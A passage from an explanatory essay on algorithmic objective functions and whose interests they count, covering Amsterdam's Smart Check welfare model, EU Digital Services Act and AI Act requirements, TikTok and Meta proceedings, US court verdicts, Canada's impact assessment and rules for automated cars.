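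The council questioned whether the city should look for suspicious applicants in this way at all. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the development team responded by removing variables that might discriminate. The city then went ahead with the pilot.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public agencies record participation in forms they can administer, such as attendance counts and coded feedback, and that these records regularly filter out demands not to deploy a system. They call this the "legibility trap." Their evidence is 22 documents about three American cases, chosen to show different versions of the problem, so it can't establish how common the trap is. They find that in Allegheny the trap operated during procurement and design, before any community engagement began.

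Amsterdam only partly fits this account, because the city's summary of the project still reports the council's advice to stop. But at the time, the city followed only the advice it could turn into a change to the model.

### What happened in the pilot

The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team had defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so it gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors and more to similar cases among Western applicants. In tests, this removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

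From April 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reporters also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. A bias test also depends on which groups the team chooses to include, and the city confirmed that it had never checked for bias against parents.

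Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Openresearch Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The reporters found that it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones. Their account deserves more weight because they had the data and explain it in greater detail. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, on a Dutch government website, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, but lists the system as out of use since September 2023.

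Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project that November because the city could not rule out discrimination. City council members, who had first heard about Smart Check the month the pilot was due to begin, endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The benefit recipients had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, but it stopped because of the pilot's results rather than their advice. Stopping did not remove the bias, because the city went back to caseworkers, who according to its own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

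Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build software to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. Such a system could use much of the same data and similar methods. Its objective would include the money that eligible people never receive, a loss that Smart Check left out.

### Fair predictors and fair terms

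Surveys about fair algorithms often have the same limit as the changes in Amsterdam. Grgić-Hlača and co-authors asked people in the United States which facts a court's software could fairly use to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. Respondents tended to accept the defendant's own criminal history and to object to facts about family or friends. Their judgments depended, among other things, on whether a fact was relevant, reliable, private or under the defendant's control.

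These answers are useful for choosing predictors, but the surveys took the forecast of reoffending as given. Respondents could object to using any fact about a defendant's family as a predictor, but they could not say whether the court should also consider how prison would affect that family.

### A standard for engineers

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a procedure that starts before a team has settled on an objective. The team describes how the system will work and whom it will affect, including people who never use it. It asks these people, or others who can speak for them, about likely benefits and harms, and considers the answers in terms of consequences, duties and effects on character. It then draws up a ranked list of values, turns them into requirements that engineers can test, and chooses design measures according to the risk that those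 requirements won't be met. Throughout, the team keeps records that explain its choices.

The delivery service could have used these steps before its first van left. By asking whom the van would affect, the team could readily have identified the people asleep on the back streets. They might say they value rest, and the team could turn this into a requirement that a van pass no more than 50 homes before dawn. An engineer could write that as a constraint, or use a noise term and check the routes it produces.

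However, the standard leaves the hard judgments to the company. Managers could follow every step, rank low costs above residents' rest, and keep the original formula. To judge whether the company had considered the residents' interests fairly, an outsider would need the ranked list and the reasons for it.

### Reviews inside companies

Companies may also examine their objectives privately. Facebook's data scientists effectively reviewed terms and weights when they studied the effects of the points for comments and angry reactions, although executives decided what to change.

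The most detailed public account of a self-driving car company's reasoning came from the investigators of Uber's fatal crash. Journalists and accident investigators mostly look at systems that have gone wrong, so their work is a poor guide to how often companies review an objective carefully before launch. Outsiders also can't distinguish a company that reviewed its objective well but kept the results private from one that never reviewed it.

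### The four tests applied

| Review | Asked whose interests had a term? | Could change the list? | Before deployment? | Reasons published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare and Gambrill, Allegheny | Partly; they weighed burdens on families but not the predicted outcome | No, they could only advise | Yes | Yes, apparently after launch |
| Gerchick and colleagues, Allegheny | Partly; they questioned the target but mainly studied predictors and scoring | No | No | Yes |
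| WeBuildAI | Yes, but the people who eat the food had no vote | Participants set the weights; researchers chose the final list | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney-exchange study | Partly; it asked which patients should have priority, but not about the main aim | Yes, but only in simulations | Yes, as research | Yes |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Yes | It influenced the predictors, but not the purpose | Yes | Yes |
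| Facebook's data scientists | Partly; they studied harm from content | They could propose changes, and executives decided | No | Through reporters |

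## What do laws and official assessments ask about the objective?

Allegheny County commissioned its ethics review voluntarily, and Facebook could keep its own studies private. A legislature can make such reviews compulsory and specify their contents. The European Union has gone further than most, with one law for online platforms and another for AI systems. The platform law covers feeds but requires only a partial account of how they rank posts. The AI law requires some developers to document what their system optimizes, but this requirement doesn't apply to ordinary feeds or cars, and the documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

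### What platforms must disclose

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. But they don't have to disclose every parameter, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*.

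TikTok could probably comply with Article 27 by writing in its terms and conditions that it considers viewing time, likes and comments, and that viewing time matters most because it best predicts interest. A reader would learn that viewing time is part of the objective, but not how much a minute of it counts relative to a like. Article 27 also doesn't require a platform to list what it leaves out. X went well beyond the article when it published its weights. Verfassungsblog (2023) called the article "some progress" and expected independent researchers with access to platform data to reveal more about the risks.

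Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning it doesn't use personal data to predict what each user will like. The law doesn't specify what that feed should optimize instead, so a list of the country's most commented posts would qualify.

These platforms must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks from their algorithms. They must take steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, and the law doesn't limit them to harm to the platform's users. Public humiliation of people like the café owner would therefore count in principle, so she has better standing here than in X's formula. But a platform can comply without adding a term for her,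 as long as it reduces the risk in another reasonable way.

### What TikTok's risk assessments left out

Platforms write these assessments themselves and publish versions of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the law and has criticized TikTok's assessments. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

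In November the Commission said that TikTok had identified some of the problems with its recommendations in its own assessments but had not analyzed them properly. A company can therefore report a risk without changing its ranking objective. The company chooses both the terms of the objective and the indicators for the assessment, so it can easily leave the same interest out of both. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024), a study of the DSA's transparency rules, argues that their effect depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them, and TikTok's case supports this.

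### From endless scrolling to viewing time

The February findings mainly concerned features that keep people on the app, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks. It also asked for changes to the recommender system, without saying which.

In July it made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the findings target infinite scroll and autoplay. Infinite scroll determines whether a feed ever ends but doesn't affect which post comes first, so Meta could remove it without changing any term or weight in its objective function.

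Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that addictive design is better understood as a property of the whole service, in which the interface, user data and ranking all help keep people using it. On that view, removing one feature may have little effect, because the ranking still selects whatever holds each person's attention.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission objected that TikTok's "For You" feed responds to interest in videos about sadness or body image by showing more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to Commission officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules because they thought the harm came from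 repetition.

According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission's suggested changes include giving more weight to users' explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time as an indicator. In the leaked TikTok formula, the second change would mean setting the weight on expected playtime to zero. The example below uses invented numbers and only two of the formula's terms.

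| | Diet video | Drawing lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 10% |
| Expected viewing time | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Points for likes (weight 10) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Points for viewing time (0.05 per second) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Score with viewing time** | **2.4** | **2.0** |
| **Score without viewing time** | **0.4** | **1.0** |

With viewing time in the formula, the diet video ranks first. If the viewer taps "not interested" on diet videos and TikTok takes 0.3 points off the score, the diet video still ranks first, with 2.1 points. The Commission similarly complained that viewing time in the real feed outweighs a user's request to see less of something.

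Dropping viewing time wouldn't help everyone. Another viewer might have a 30 percent chance of liking the diet video, which would then earn 3 points from likes alone and rank first under either formula. The Commission says that both likes and viewing can lead people into a rabbit hole. To protect this viewer, TikTok would need another measure, perhaps a limit on how many such videos it shows in a row.

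The evidence is hard to judge from outside because officials keep some of their tests secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. Officials say they spent two and a half years building their methods, obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate," according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. None of these findings is final. If the Commission confirms one, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

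TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Martin mentions a Bloomberg report on an internal review. According to the report, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about a tenth of its users. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes helped.

### A rule about engagement for children

The DSA already requires platforms that minors can use to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this duty suggest adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. Much of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, concerns the age at which children may have accounts. But the proposal also includes safeguards for recommender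 systems based on profiling, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*. Martin writes that it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

This comes close to a legal rule about which terms an objective function may contain, but the word "solely" could let a platform comply without changing much. The platform could add a term for children's survey answers, give it a tiny weight and leave almost every feed in the same order, just as the delivery van still took the back streets when the service gave noise a weight of 0.02 per home. Unless the final law or its guidance specifies how much the other signals must count, a regulator would have to compare the feeds before and after the change.

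### Damages without a new formula

American courts have moved faster than the Commission to make companies pay. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a minor. Her lawyers blamed features including endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

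The companies asked for a new trial, arguing that Section 230 protected them. This 1996 federal law generally shields internet companies from liability for what users post. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June because the law doesn't address the companies' own design choices and she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Both companies plan to appeal.

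In its verdict, the jury treated design as something a company can be negligent about, which matters for the thousands of similar cases now pending. But the jury awarded damages after considering a whole set of features, so Meta can learn little about its objective from the award and can't infer which term, if any, it should remove.

In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million to treat the harm.

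He considered many people whom a ranking formula leaves out. He wrote that the harm does "not stay contained by its platforms" (quoted in Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*), and he named families, schools, hospitals and the police among those who bear it.

But Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its ranking. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes the order as granting "no abatement relief" concerning the design of Meta's algorithms. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he couldn't order such a change or restrict infinite scroll and autoplay. By rawveg's account, he had still rejected Section 230 as a defense against liability. A court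 may find it easier to make a company pay for harm its ranking caused than to dictate which speech it should rank first.

The changes the judge did order are mostly constraints. Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (an average of three hours a day), stop sending them notifications overnight and during school, and hide like counts on their posts. Within that limit, Meta may still rank posts by whatever keeps a teenager reading. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) notes that the measures apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline to introduce them. Meta says it will appeal.

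Damages might still change the formula indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to count it. But the $567 million won't change with next year's harm in New Mexico, so its effect on the weights depends on how many successful suits Meta expects from other states. More than 40 states have filed nuisance suits against social media companies.

### The AI Act's technical file

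The EU's AI Act contains the most direct requirement to document the objective. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits, must keep a technical file, which regulators can demand but the public can't. Annex IV requires the file to state what the developers designed the system to optimize for, how relevant its different parameters are, and why they made the main design choices.

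A second document comes from the organization that uses the system. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must name the categories of people likely to be affected and the specific harms those people could suffer. They must report the results to a regulator, and public bodies must also register a summary.

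If Amsterdam had prepared these two documents for Smart Check, the technical file would have stated that the model looked for applications worth investigating. The rights assessment would have listed welfare applicants, and perhaps their children. But it would probably have missed people who are entitled to benefits and never apply. The act requires the assessment to identify people affected by the system's use, whereas these people lose out because the city built this system instead of another.

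The act also applies only to software that infers how to produce its results. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the act wouldn't cover Stanford's vaccine formula. Ordinary feeds aren't on the act's high-risk list.

The duties do not bind anyone yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

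### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored online questionnaire, before they let software make or support decisions about people. Departments publish the results, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human decision-maker.

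Several questions come close to asking whose interests have a term in the objective. Departments must say whether the people they serve are particularly vulnerable and rate the likely effects on rights, health, economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems. Another question asks them to describe any trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the program's objectives. Under the same requirement, Arkansas officials would have had to answer that question before they cut anyone's home care, and Ethel Jacobs's lawyers could have read the answer.

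A department that never considered a trade-off can truthfully leave the trade-off question blank. Written answers to questions like this don't affect the score. The score measures how much is at stake, so a department can lower it by adding safeguards such as consultation and training without changing the formula.

### Rules for cars

Carmakers face few rules about everyday risk but several about emergencies. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, protecting human life comes first, and cars should be programmed to allow damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. When a crash is unavoidable, the software may not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. The commission also ruled out trading off one victim against another, though it thought programming cars to reduce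 the number of injuries could be justified.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving and the EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles both forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics. Under the EU rules, a car also may not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it, and it should take into account how vulnerable other road users are.

This last rule appears to forbid a planner from counting only its passenger's risk in an emergency. It doesn't decide between minimizing the total risk and protecting the worst-off person, since both take the cyclist into account. The rule concerns critical situations, so it may not apply to ordinary overtaking. It is also unclear whether the rule allows the Munich planner's discount for people at fault, because the discount depends on what someone did, not on who they are.

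ISO 39003, a voluntary international standard from 2023, gives manufacturers ethical questions to consider during design. It deliberately doesn't specify how a car should resolve a trade-off.

### Regulating outcomes instead

Many of these laws regulate effects and leave the formula to the company, for good reasons. According to Mick, X changed its weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, so a regulator's approval of the August formula would have been out of date within weeks. A company could also get around a ban on one term by using a similar one. If viewing time were forbidden, using the predicted chance of watching to the end would have nearly the same effect.

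A formula may also reveal less than it seems to. When X released its new code in January, media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the algorithm's biases had moved from the code into the trained model. Officials in the TikTok case said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the care-management software's scores with medical records to measure the harm its target variable caused.

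Regulating outcomes can also leave out some people's interests, because somebody has to choose which outcomes to measure. A regulator who measures teenagers' sleep and anxiety will miss what a feed does to the people its users talk about. Some harms are hard to trace to any one company. If several platforms reward nastier politics, each can reasonably say that nobody has proved its share of the harm. Waiting for measurable harm also means that some people will be injured or miss a transplant before the regulator acts. Anyone with the lung formula could have worked out before May 2026 that Ruth would fall behind Martin.

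Requiring developers to state a system's objective avoids most of the problems with approving formulas. Under Annex IV, developers can change their weights as long as they keep a current description of what the system optimizes. If the maker of the care-management software had published one sentence saying that the software ranked patients by predicted spending, a hospital could have asked what happens to patients who are ill but cost little.
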